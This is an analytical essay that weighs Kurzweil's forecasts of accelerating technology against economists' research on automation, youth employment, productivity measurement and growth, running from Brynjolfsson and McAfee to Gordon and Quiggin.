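Kling noticed that Kurzweil had made similar predictions before. In a chapter on the year 2009, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that most people would talk to their computers instead of typing, translation software would be routine, and at least half of business transactions would take place online. People would wear perhaps a dozen computers in their clothes and jewellery, and doctors would almost always work with an expert system to make a diagnosis. In 2014, Kling judged most of these predictions too optimistic, and his high-school students laughed at the automatic captions on his video lectures.

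Kling wrote that chips had become as powerful as Moore's law predicted, but the applications had not followed. *The Second Machine Age* seemed to him to promise the same applications again. He warned that some might not arrive for several decades, "if ever", though he allowed that Brynjolfsson and McAfee might be right about a turning point.

Kling was right that computing power alone had not produced the applications on time, but he was too pessimistic about how long they would take. Within about ten years of his review, captions and translation were routine, and hundreds of millions of people were typing or talking to assistants that understood ordinary language. He had found a delay of ten or fifteen years between having enough computing power and having a working product. That delay counts against Kurzweil's dates but fits Brynjolfsson and McAfee's theory rather well, although their remarks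 about driverless cars show that they sometimes forgot it.

### From AlphaGo to transformative AI

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game in which even experts can't fully explain their moves. According to Undark's *Five Questions for Erik Brynjolfsson*, the speed of such advances surprised Brynjolfsson and McAfee too, and Brynjolfsson said the second machine age was already in its second wave.

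Their next book, *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), begins with AlphaGo and explains the neural nets that the earlier book had passed over. It treats learning from examples as the start of a second phase of the second machine age, because computers could now acquire skills that people have but can't describe. The book advises companies to reconsider how they divide work between minds and machines, products and platforms, and their own staff and outside crowds. Brynjolfsson and McAfee are more impressed by the machines than before but no more fatalistic, and they end by telling readers to ask what they want to do with technology, not what it will do to them.

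Brynjolfsson took up that question in "The Turing Trap", a 2022 essay in the journal *Dædalus*. For Kurzweil, a machine that can pass for a person is the milestone that shows the Singularity is coming. Brynjolfsson thinks it is the wrong goal. A machine that imitates a worker can replace the worker, whose wage then can't stay much above the machine's cost. The trap is that workers who are no longer needed lose their bargaining power, and with it much of their political influence, so they can't easily get a share of the new wealth through taxes and public spending. A machine that instead does what people cannot do makes them more productive and keeps them indispensable.

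Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating human abilities is too modest a goal. Suppose that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built robots that did all the work of his own time. The Greeks would have had plenty of pots, tunics and carts without any labour, but no antibiotics or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then came from new things rather than from making the old ones with fewer people. Yet he says that inventors, managers and governments all tend to favour replacing workers. Inventors want to match human abilities, managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign it, and the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

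The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb answered in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that a machine can help one person by replacing another's skill. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the streets. Navigation software made that knowledge much less valuable and let anyone who could drive compete with them. The software imitated an expert, so a policy against imitation would have protected a few well-paid drivers from many poorer ones. Brynjolfsson could reply that the new drivers still had a job because the software could not drive. His argument is strongest where machines take over a whole job, and applies less to the more common case where they take over part of one.

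By 2025 Brynjolfsson was preparing for much larger changes. With Agrawal and Anton Korinek, he wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, to at least three to five times its historical average and keeps it there. If the average is 1 percent a year, productivity would double every 14 to 23 years instead of every 70. That would be an enormous change, though still far below explosive growth. The agenda includes safety risks and the concentration of power among its nine subjects, and it is written as though transformative AI were approaching. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that American productivity figures had begun to show the benefits of AI. He had earlier bet against the economist Robert Gordon that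 such benefits would come.

Brynjolfsson is now closer to Kurzweil than he was in 2014, when he and McAfee thought there was a long way to go. He now treats machines that can do most human work as something economists should plan for. He has not adopted Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with machines, or his date, and "The Turing Trap" is an argument against Kurzweil's confidence that the gains will reach everyone. Kurzweil would answer that people who merge with the machines can't become useless beside them. That answer works only if people can afford to merge, and if the merger comes soon enough after 2029 to help those who have lost their work to machines.

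McAfee's views have changed less. In *More from Less* (2019) he argued that rich countries had learned to grow while using fewer raw materials. *Generally Faster*, a report he wrote in 2024 as a visiting fellow at Google, treats generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as one more general-purpose technology. He expects it to spread faster than electricity did, because people can use it in plain language on devices they already own. A company can give its staff such a tool in an afternoon, though it may need years to reorganise their work around it.

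## What writers on automation expect for human work

McAfee expects companies to reorganise their staff around AI, which assumes that the staff will still be worth paying. Writers on automation disagree about whether they will be. Kurzweil thinks people will keep moving into better jobs and eventually merge with the machines. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur turned author, expects machines to destroy jobs faster than the economy creates them. The economist David Autor thinks that automating part of a job usually makes the rest of it more valuable. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo think the outcome depends on which machines people choose to build.

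### Kurzweil's skill ladder

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that for two centuries automation had removed jobs "at the bottom of the skill ladder" and created better-paid ones at the top. People gained the skills for these new jobs by staying in school longer. He estimated that over 120 years, inflation-adjusted spending per pupil had risen tenfold and the number of college students a hundredfold.

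History so far supports Kurzweil. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, yet the rest did not end up idle. But his own figures suggest that schooling can't keep people ahead for much longer. The tenfold rise he gives for schooling over 120 years is one doubling every 36 years, and in 2001 he thought the price-performance of computing was doubling every year.

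Kurzweil is less comfortable about the transition in the jobs chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He admits that AI can make a skill unnecessary altogether, as driverless cars do with driving, and calls this "nonskilling". He expects governments to support people through the change. At TED in 2018, he predicted that rich countries would have a universal basic income by the early 2030s, that people could live very well on it, and that their main worry would be finding meaning. In the longer run, he expects people to stop competing with AI because it will be part of them.

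The merger might keep people capable without keeping their labour valuable. An employer will pay for a brain connected to a machine only if the pair does better work than the machine alone. Kurzweil expects the machines of the mid-2040s to have vastly more capacity than all human brains, so the brain's contribution could be tiny. He argues that the nonbiological part should count as human too, because human civilisation created it, but calling it human doesn't determine who gets paid for its work.

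### Ford and the missing customers

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), Ford pictures the mass market as a tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a person, and its brightness is that person's purchasing power. When a business automates, the lights of the workers it dismisses grow dim. The business saves their wages and loses few sales, since few of its customers are its own workers. But if most businesses automate, the whole tunnel darkens and all of them lose sales. Prospect's *Is technology set to steal your job?* (2014) expresses his worry as a question about who will buy what the robots make.

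Martin Ford argues in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that automation could cause mass unemployment long before machines reach human-level intelligence. The book is mostly about specialised systems that do one kind of work cheaply. Ford discusses Kurzweil near the end and treats the Singularity as speculative, because it requires a general machine intelligence that nobody yet knew how to build. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford interviewed Kurzweil and 22 other prominent people in AI, and asked them by what year human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The eighteen who answered gave an average of 2099. Kurzweil's answer, 2029, was the earliest.

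Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a competitive market drives technology forward. But if Ford is right about the order of events, companies whose customers have lost their incomes would have less reason to pay for the research that Kurzweil's later steps require.

Ford's argument about demand is incomplete, because the wages a company saves go to customers as lower prices or to owners as higher profits. Suppose $100 billion a year moves from workers who spend 95 percent of their income to owners who spend 60 percent. Consumer spending falls by $35 billion, not $100 billion, and total demand falls only if the owners' extra savings don't pay for new investment. Ford's argument therefore requires concentrated ownership and a shortage of profitable investments as well as job losses. A government could also restore much of the demand by taxing the owners and giving the money to everyone else. Ford himself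 proposes something like this, a guaranteed income that he put at about $10,000 a year per adult in 2015.

Prospect objected instead that Ford had committed the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. I don't think this can be right as stated, because Ford claims that machines could also do the new jobs that rising demand creates. His timing is more open to criticism, since the decade after *Rise of the Robots* brought no mass unemployment to the United States apart from the pandemic.

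### Autor and the tasks that remain

Autor argues from the fact that a job consists of many tasks, of which a machine usually takes over only some. If an architect spends half her week drafting and half designing, software that drafts instantly lets her design twice as many buildings, which makes an hour of her time more valuable. Whether architects as a group gain depends on how many more designs customers order. Firms need 50 percent more architects if lower fees triple the number of orders, but 25 percent fewer if orders rise by only half.

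David Autor's best-known example, in "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" (2015), is the cash machine. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time advising customers and selling loans.

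The example became less convincing once customers began to bank by phone and stopped visiting branches. By 2023, fewer than 400,000 tellers were left. Automation made the tellers' remaining tasks more valuable only while customers still needed a person to do them.

Autor also argued that people would keep the tasks they can do without being able to state the rules they use, such as recognising a face or judging whether a joke will offend, because programmers had to write the rules down. He called this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor sorted work into routine and non-routine, and each of those into manual and mental. Computers and robots had taken over routine work of both kinds, such as typing and assembly. Many of those jobs paid middling wages, so employment shifted towards both better-paid and worse-paid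 work. This fits Kurzweil's ladder poorly, since jobs were disappearing from the middle.

Machine learning has greatly weakened the paradox, because neural nets such as AlphaGo don't need anyone to write the rules down. Autor discussed this possibility in 2015 but found the programs of the time inconsistent. Now a language model can write a tactful letter of refusal, although few people could say exactly what makes one tactful. Automating a task now depends mainly on whether anyone has recorded enough examples of it. The web holds millions of letters, but very little about what a plumber's hands feel behind a wall. Work like the plumber's may stay human for longer, though a company that wants the data can pay people to collect it.

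Autor has since focused more on what people could do with machines. In a 2024 essay in *Noema*, he suggested that AI could help nurses, for example, make some decisions now reserved for doctors. This would help nurses and patients, but it might lower doctors' pay because their expertise would become less scarce.

### Acemoglu and Restrepo on displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo put the loss of old tasks and the creation of new ones into one model. In its simplest version, customers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task, and workers do a share *s* of the tasks while machines do the rest. The labour share then equals *s*, which gives

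wage = *s* × output per hour

Suppose workers do 60 percent of the tasks and output is $50 an hour, so that the wage is $30. Machines then take over more tasks, and the workers' share falls to 50 percent. If output per hour rises by 10 percent to $55, the wage falls to $27.50. Output would have to rise by 20 percent to keep the wage at $30. The worst automation for workers is therefore the kind that replaces them without raising output much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies, and self-checkout machines are an example. If people then invent enough new work to bring the workers' share back to 60 percent, with output still at $55, the wage rises to $33.

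Both the loss of jobs to automation and the creation of new kinds of jobs are visible in American data. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Autor and three colleagues found that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

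Acemoglu and Restrepo don't think the balance between automation and new tasks is automatic. Like Brynjolfsson in "The Turing Trap", they think that taxes and managers' habits influence whether engineers build replacements for workers or tools for them. Kurzweil would doubt that anyone can steer technology this way for long. Acemoglu and Restrepo have the stronger argument for the near future, since a government can change a tax next year. But their model assumes that people start with an advantage in new tasks. A machine that learns a new job as quickly as a person would remove that advantage, and changing taxes would not restore it.

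Acemoglu used a similar method to forecast the gains from AI in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that companies would find it profitable in about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Two experiments suggested an average saving of 27 percent in labour costs, which came to about 14.4 percent of total costs:

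0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of about 0.66 percent over a decade. He lowered the estimate to about 0.5 percent because AI would take on the easiest tasks first.

The estimate's multiplication is correct, but its inputs date from the first years of generative AI. The experiments tested a chatbot that helped people write and a tool that suggested replies to customer-service staff. If companies found AI profitable in twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the estimate would be four times as large. It also leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in October 2024, told MIT News that December that half a percent was better than nothing but disappointing compared with what the industry had promised. He complained that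 companies were using AI too much to automate work and too little to give workers expertise. He has continued to argue, with Autor and the economist Simon Johnson, for what they call "pro-worker" AI.

### Young workers in 2026

The most detailed evidence about generative AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then tracked employment by age.

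They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

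In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a related pattern in France. They examined permanent contracts between January 2019 and March 2026 and a survey of how companies use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that employers were hiring about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 a year on such contracts in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists.

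| Change since November 2022 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| US employment, ages 35–49 | about +10% | +5% to +16% |
| French permanent hires, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| French permanent contracts ending, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

Neither country shows the mass job loss that Ford predicted. Companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. In France, companies that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* summary. The drop in hiring may be how displacement begins, because not replacing someone who leaves is easier than dismissing anyone. It could also be the effect of a slow economy on people just starting out.

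The American results fit Kurzweil's ladder worst. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers are college graduates. So young people were losing ground in many of the jobs that education was supposed to lead to, while jobs requiring less education grew. Experienced workers in the exposed jobs did well, which means the senior jobs still exist. But people usually gain experience in junior jobs, so a company that stops hiring juniors may run short of experts later.

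Brynjolfsson and colleagues have evidence for the distinction Acemoglu and Restrepo draw. Using records of requests to the AI model Claude, they separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with employment about 10 percentage points weaker among young workers, and the association shrank with age. Greater use of AI as a helper was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

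They also gave Autor's idea a rough test. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Only the second result remains statistically significant after accounting for the share of graduates. Machine learning may have weakened Polanyi's paradox, but experience apparently still protected workers in 2026.

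Pay changed little in the payroll data. Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that automating the simple parts of a job raises its wage, while automating the expert parts lowers it. Pay may have changed little because both are happening at once, or because employers are slow to change salaries. The data also exclude bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in well-paid jobs exposed to automation.

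It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points after the researchers accounted for education. They note that this control could be removing some of AI's effect, since AI is good at what schools teach. Employment in exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later decline was a return to normal, although the gap passed its old level in late 2022 and kept widening. National survey data are a bigger concern because they show a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 in the payroll sample.

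Statistics Canada was more doubtful still, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The decline may have an ordinary cause, such as a weak market for first-time job seekers. The French figures are partly consistent with this, because hiring fell by 7.5 percent even in the jobs least exposed to AI. A general slowdown can't explain why the exposed jobs did so much worse in France and the United States, but something about those jobs other than their exposure to AI might.

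Earlier French evidence supports Autor's optimism. In *How different uses of AI shape labor demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that companies which adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both sales and employment. Those companies were using older kinds of AI, however. The roughly 7,000 French companies that Genre and Parpais surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, and they did not expect to cut their prices much. That would be bad for workers, because lower prices are one of the main ways automation increases demand for labour.

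### If machines could do every task

All these studies compare jobs that AI affects a lot with jobs that it affects less. The method would fail if machines could do everything, because employment and wages might fall in every occupation at once and the comparison would show no gap. The results also don't show where people would go in such a world, since a young American who couldn't find work as a programmer in 2026 could still look for a less exposed job, and those jobs were growing.

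People might still find work if machines could do every task, but few could earn more than it cost to run a machine in their place. The exceptions would be people in jobs where customers want a human, such as acting on stage or leading a religious service. Autor's argument depends on there being some task that machines do badly, and new tasks help workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model only if people do them better than machines. Kurzweil and Ford have both considered what happens when neither condition holds, and both would pay people an income whether or not they work. Kurzweil expects that income to buy a lot because machines will make most things cheap. Machines can't make more land in city centers, though, so people could still spend much of it on rent.

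## Does cheaper computing raise economic growth?

If machines are eventually going to make most things cheap, economic growth should speed up before then. Kurzweil predicted this in 2001, with figures, but American growth has stayed close to its old rate. He says the statistics miss some of the growth. The economist Robert Gordon thinks computers have changed life less than older inventions did, and Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from computing take time to appear. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, asked what happens to total spending on computing as its price falls.

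### The forecast of 2001

Kurzweil began the economic part of his 2001 essay with a heading claiming that the growth of the 1990s "was not a bubble". By then the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, had lost about half its value, and it lost more than half of the remainder by October 2002. Kurzweil wrote that investors were forecasting linear growth. If they all adopted his exponential view, he argued, the $20 trillion of shares then on the market should triple in price, a gain of $40 trillion. He didn't expect everyone to agree at once, but he did predict "a strong continuing updraft for the market" over several years.

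He gave no calculation for the tripling. In the textbook formula, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the growth they expect. If they demand 7 percent, the price is 33 times the dividend when they expect 4 percent growth and 100 times when they expect 6. Two extra points of permanent growth are enough to triple prices, and Kurzweil was predicting far more. Once expected permanent growth reaches 7 percent, the formula gives no finite price, so investors would have to demand higher returns too. A column in TCS Daily (2005) concluded more modestly that if Kurzweil was right, investors would keep underestimating growth and shareholders would keep earning more than they expected.

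Kurzweil's growth forecast is easier to check. He wrote that the underlying growth rate would "double approximately every decade", and he thought the economy could already grow faster than the 3.5 percent a year that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, considered safe. Starting from 3.5 percent in 2001, his rule gives 7 percent in 2011, 14 percent in 2021 and about 20 percent in 2026. The American economy is now about 1.7 times its 2001 size, whereas growth at those rates would have made it nine or ten times as large.

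The rule doesn't fit the past either. Running it backwards from 2001 gives growth of 0.1 percent in 1951 and 0.003 percent in 1901, but the American economy grew by roughly 3 percent a year over the twentieth century. Kurzweil wrote that the rise in the growth rate had been too small to notice until the 1990s, but that can't be true of a rate that doubles every ten years.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, early in the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", because companies with better information would not pile up unsold stock. But the recession of 2007–09 was the deepest since the 1930s. It began in housing and banking, where better stock control did not help.

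Growth has picked up recently, but unevenly. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the rate was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

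Labour productivity is a better guide than GDP to technology's effect, because GDP also rises when people work more hours. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, with an estimate for the boom around 2000 by University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026).

| Period | US labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
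| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but at about its postwar average and more slowly than when Kurzweil wrote his essay in 2001. One strong quarter is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Kurzweil noted that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in one quarter of 2000, and he took this as a sign that it was reaching "the steep part of the exponential curve". The boom ended a few years later. Productivity grew at a similar rate, 4.9 percent, in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures also change a lot as better data arrive, and the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent.

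### What GDP leaves out

Kurzweil conceded in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that productivity growth, "as traditionally measured", had slowed since the 1990s. He thinks most of the missing growth happened but wasn't counted. In a passage that FAI quotes, he recalls the computer he used as a student at MIT, which cost $3.1 million in 1963, or about $30 million in 2023 dollars. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

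This example is weaker than it looks because American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. If a $1,000 computer is twice as good as last year's, it counts as about twice as much real output. The effect on GDP is small because growth in each product counts in proportion to what people spend on it, and they spend a limited part of their income on phones.

Free services are a better case, because statisticians count them mostly through advertising. Kurzweil values them by the time people spend on them. Americans who use social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, for about 186 million users, that comes to $287 billion a year. For all social media, at about two hours a day, he gets a value of over $1 trillion, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue.

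Even if we accept the trillion dollars, it explains little of the shortfall. It was about 5 percent of American GDP in 2020. If all of it had appeared in the previous fifteen years, it would have added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, but growth in those years fell short of Kurzweil's rule by an average of about six points a year. The same method would also add a large sum to GDP for 1980, when Americans already watched hours of free television a day. Uncounted value can explain a slowdown only if it has grown faster than it used to.

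Brynjolfsson has produced the best evidence for Kurzweil's side. With Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, he asked thousands of Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up a free service. In 2017 the median answer for a year without search engines was $17,530. For email it was $8,414, and for digital maps $3,648. Multiplying the figure for search by 250 million adults gives $4.4 trillion, or 22 percent of that year's GDP. Spread over twenty years, this would add about one percentage point a year to growth.

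One percentage point a year would be a lot, but the answers about search were hypothetical, and people usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. When the researchers offered people real money in 2017 to give up Facebook for a month, the median price was $38. In later work with other economists, Brynjolfsson estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have raised measured American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. Statisticians therefore probably miss some real benefits, but far less than Kurzweil's forecast requires.

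Chad Syverson tested the argument more directly in "Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown" (2017). He calculated that if productivity had kept growing after 2004 at the previous decade's rate, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015. Most published estimates of the internet's value fell far short of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries and was no larger in those that used or made more digital technology, though it should have been if uncounted digital goods were the cause. For such goods to account for even a modest part of the gap, the industries that make them would have to have grown several times as fast as official figures show.

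Several economists on a panel run by the Kent Clark Center took a similar view. Richard Schmalensee of MIT, for example, thought mismeasurement might play a part but saw no evidence that it was the main cause.

If Kurzweil is right that this abundance goes uncounted, it would not pay for pensions or medical care because, as FAI points out, a government can't easily tax value that never appears in a transaction. The universal income that Kurzweil expects for people without work would also need a tax base. FAI adds that better computers may even lower measured output if games become so good that young men choose to work less.

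### Gordon on the inventions that came before

On the same panel, William Nordhaus referred people to Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argues that nothing is missing, and that the inventions that spread between 1870 and 1970 changed life more than computers have and cannot be repeated. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, the telephone, modern chemicals and antibiotics arrived within a few decades of one another. In the 1880s a North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water eliminated that work, so later improvements in plumbing could not save the same labor again.

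Many of the gains could happen only once, such as the move from farms to cities. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a passenger jet by 1958, and has hardly got faster since. American kitchens changed so much between 1870 and 1970 that a cook from the end of that period would have been lost in a kitchen from the start of it, but they have changed much less since then.

Gordon finds the same pattern in total factor productivity. By his estimates, it grew 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and 0.6 percent between 1970 and 1994. Computers and the internet raised growth to 1.0 percent for the next ten years, and then it fell to 0.4 percent. He sees the digital revolution as real but narrow, because it transformed entertainment, communication and office work while leaving food, housing and transport much as they were. To illustrate this, he asks people whether they would rather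 give up everything invented since 2002, keeping the computers of that year, or give up running water and indoor toilets.

Robert Gordon also expects inequality, public debt, an ageing population and schooling that has stopped expanding to hold incomes back. He forecast that labour productivity would grow 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040.

Gordon's history is a serious problem for Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, 1970 to 2020 should have brought 32 times as much change as the fifty years before, and in most of daily life it didn't. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) support Gordon with a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of new ideas per researcher had been falling for decades in several fields, including those behind Moore's law, whereas the law of accelerating returns implies that new ideas should get easier to find.

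Gordon's account of past growth is more convincing than his forecast. The fact that indoor plumbing can be introduced only once is not evidence about inventions that don't exist yet. A forecaster in 1870 could have made the same argument about the great inventions of the previous century. Gordon has good reasons to think that the computers of 2015 would not bring back the growth of the 1950s, but those reasons don't apply well to machines that can do research.

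### The J-curve and the bet

Brynjolfsson accepts that productivity growth was low but draws a different conclusion from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) contrasts AI's impressive progress with the disappointing statistics. The three economists later used the productivity J-curve, named after a line that dips before it rises, to explain how both could be true.

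The dip comes from work that accountants treat as a cost. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around a new technology. It sells $9 million of goods instead of $10 million, so its measured productivity falls 10 percent. Yet those ten people made something valuable, and Syverson observes that statisticians would have counted it as output if it had been an office building.

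Later the ten workers return to ordinary work, and the reorganised company produces $11.5 million a year. Measured productivity rises from $90,000 to $115,000 per worker, or 28 percent, although the company is only 15 percent more productive than it was at the start. The official figures first understate the gain and then overstate it because they don't include the new organisation as capital. Syverson and his colleagues concluded from studies of earlier technologies that the understatement could last well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10 percent.

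Syverson's work on this theory is consistent with his earlier argument against mismeasurement. He had rejected the idea that free consumer goods explain the slowdown, whereas the J-curve concerns investment inside companies. This focus also makes the theory less helpful to Kurzweil, who argues that the benefits have already arrived but are missing from the statistics. According to the J-curve, a large part of the benefit is still to come and will eventually appear in GDP.

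The main weakness of the J-curve theory is that it fits almost any productivity data for a while. Stagnant productivity can be explained as companies still investing, and rising productivity as companies collecting the returns. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

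Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that American productivity in private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered it on the website Long Bets for $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet". McAfee recalls in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post from early 2026, that Gordon thought 1.8 percent too high because productivity had grown only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s.

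Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. Gordon would win only if it grew less than about 0.8 percent a year for the remaining three and a quarter years, which would be slower than in the decade he used as his benchmark.

Winning the bet would not show that AI caused the faster growth. Syverson dates that growth from the middle of 2022, when companies were still spending little on AI. Americans had also started many new businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, and either could have raised productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff found that AI's effect on total productivity had so far been small, and they thought the recent improvement probably had older causes. They did most of the work by June, however, before the strong third quarter.

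Another possibility, which McAfee attributes to their co-author Daniel Rock, is that the gains now in the statistics come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up. That fits the timing better, but the evidence is thin. When Syverson compared industries, those that used more AI had tended to speed up more, but the link was so weak that it could have been chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retailing, which had sped up a lot while using little AI, though he admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky.

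A lot of public money now depends on the answer. In February the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the American government's finances, added a gain from AI to its projections for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* estimates that federal borrowing could rise by a further $2.2 trillion over ten years if the recent productivity gains prove temporary.

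### Quiggin's knife-edge

Gordon and Brynjolfsson disagree about how useful computers are, but neither view includes an estimate of how much growth to expect when computing gets cheaper. In *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin (2005) approached that problem through demand. He had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach Australia, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship, though he could have downloaded many other books in minutes. In his view, technology was advancing rapidly in areas close to computing but very slowly nearly everywhere else. In *Singularity review repost*, Quiggin (2012) added that a haircut or a restaurant meal took as much labour as it had a century earlier.

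He took Moore's law seriously and saw two possible outcomes. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case computing would become like air, essential but too cheap to matter to the growth rate. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each activity would start improving as fast as computing. He estimated that the rate of progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

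The effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Total spending on computing rises if the elasticity is above 1, because purchases grow faster than the price falls, and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose people spend $5 of every $100 on computing and $95 on everything else. The price of computing halves every two years, which amounts to productivity growth of about 35 percent a year, while productivity in the rest of the economy grows 1 percent a year. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts out at 0.05 × 35 + 0.95 × 1, or 2.7 percent a year. After ten years, computing costs one thirty-second as much as it did at the start.

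| Elasticity of demand for computing | Spending on computing after ten years, out of $100 | Growth of the whole economy by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.88 | 1.3% a year |
| 1 | $5.00 | 2.7% a year |
| 1.5 | $28.28 | 10.5% a year |

Computing improves at the same rate in all three rows. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth still falls by half. With an elasticity of 1.5, computing accounts for the whole economy after about seventeen years, and growth approaches 35 percent a year. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is almost exactly 1, a condition Quiggin called a "knife-edge". Nordhaus later built formal tests on a related idea, how easily computing can replace other inputs.

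It would be a strange coincidence for the elasticity to sit so close to 1 for decades, and Quiggin offered a reason. Many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy takes several times more computing than the last. (He first gave such problems the wrong mathematical name, and a reader corrected him within the hour.)

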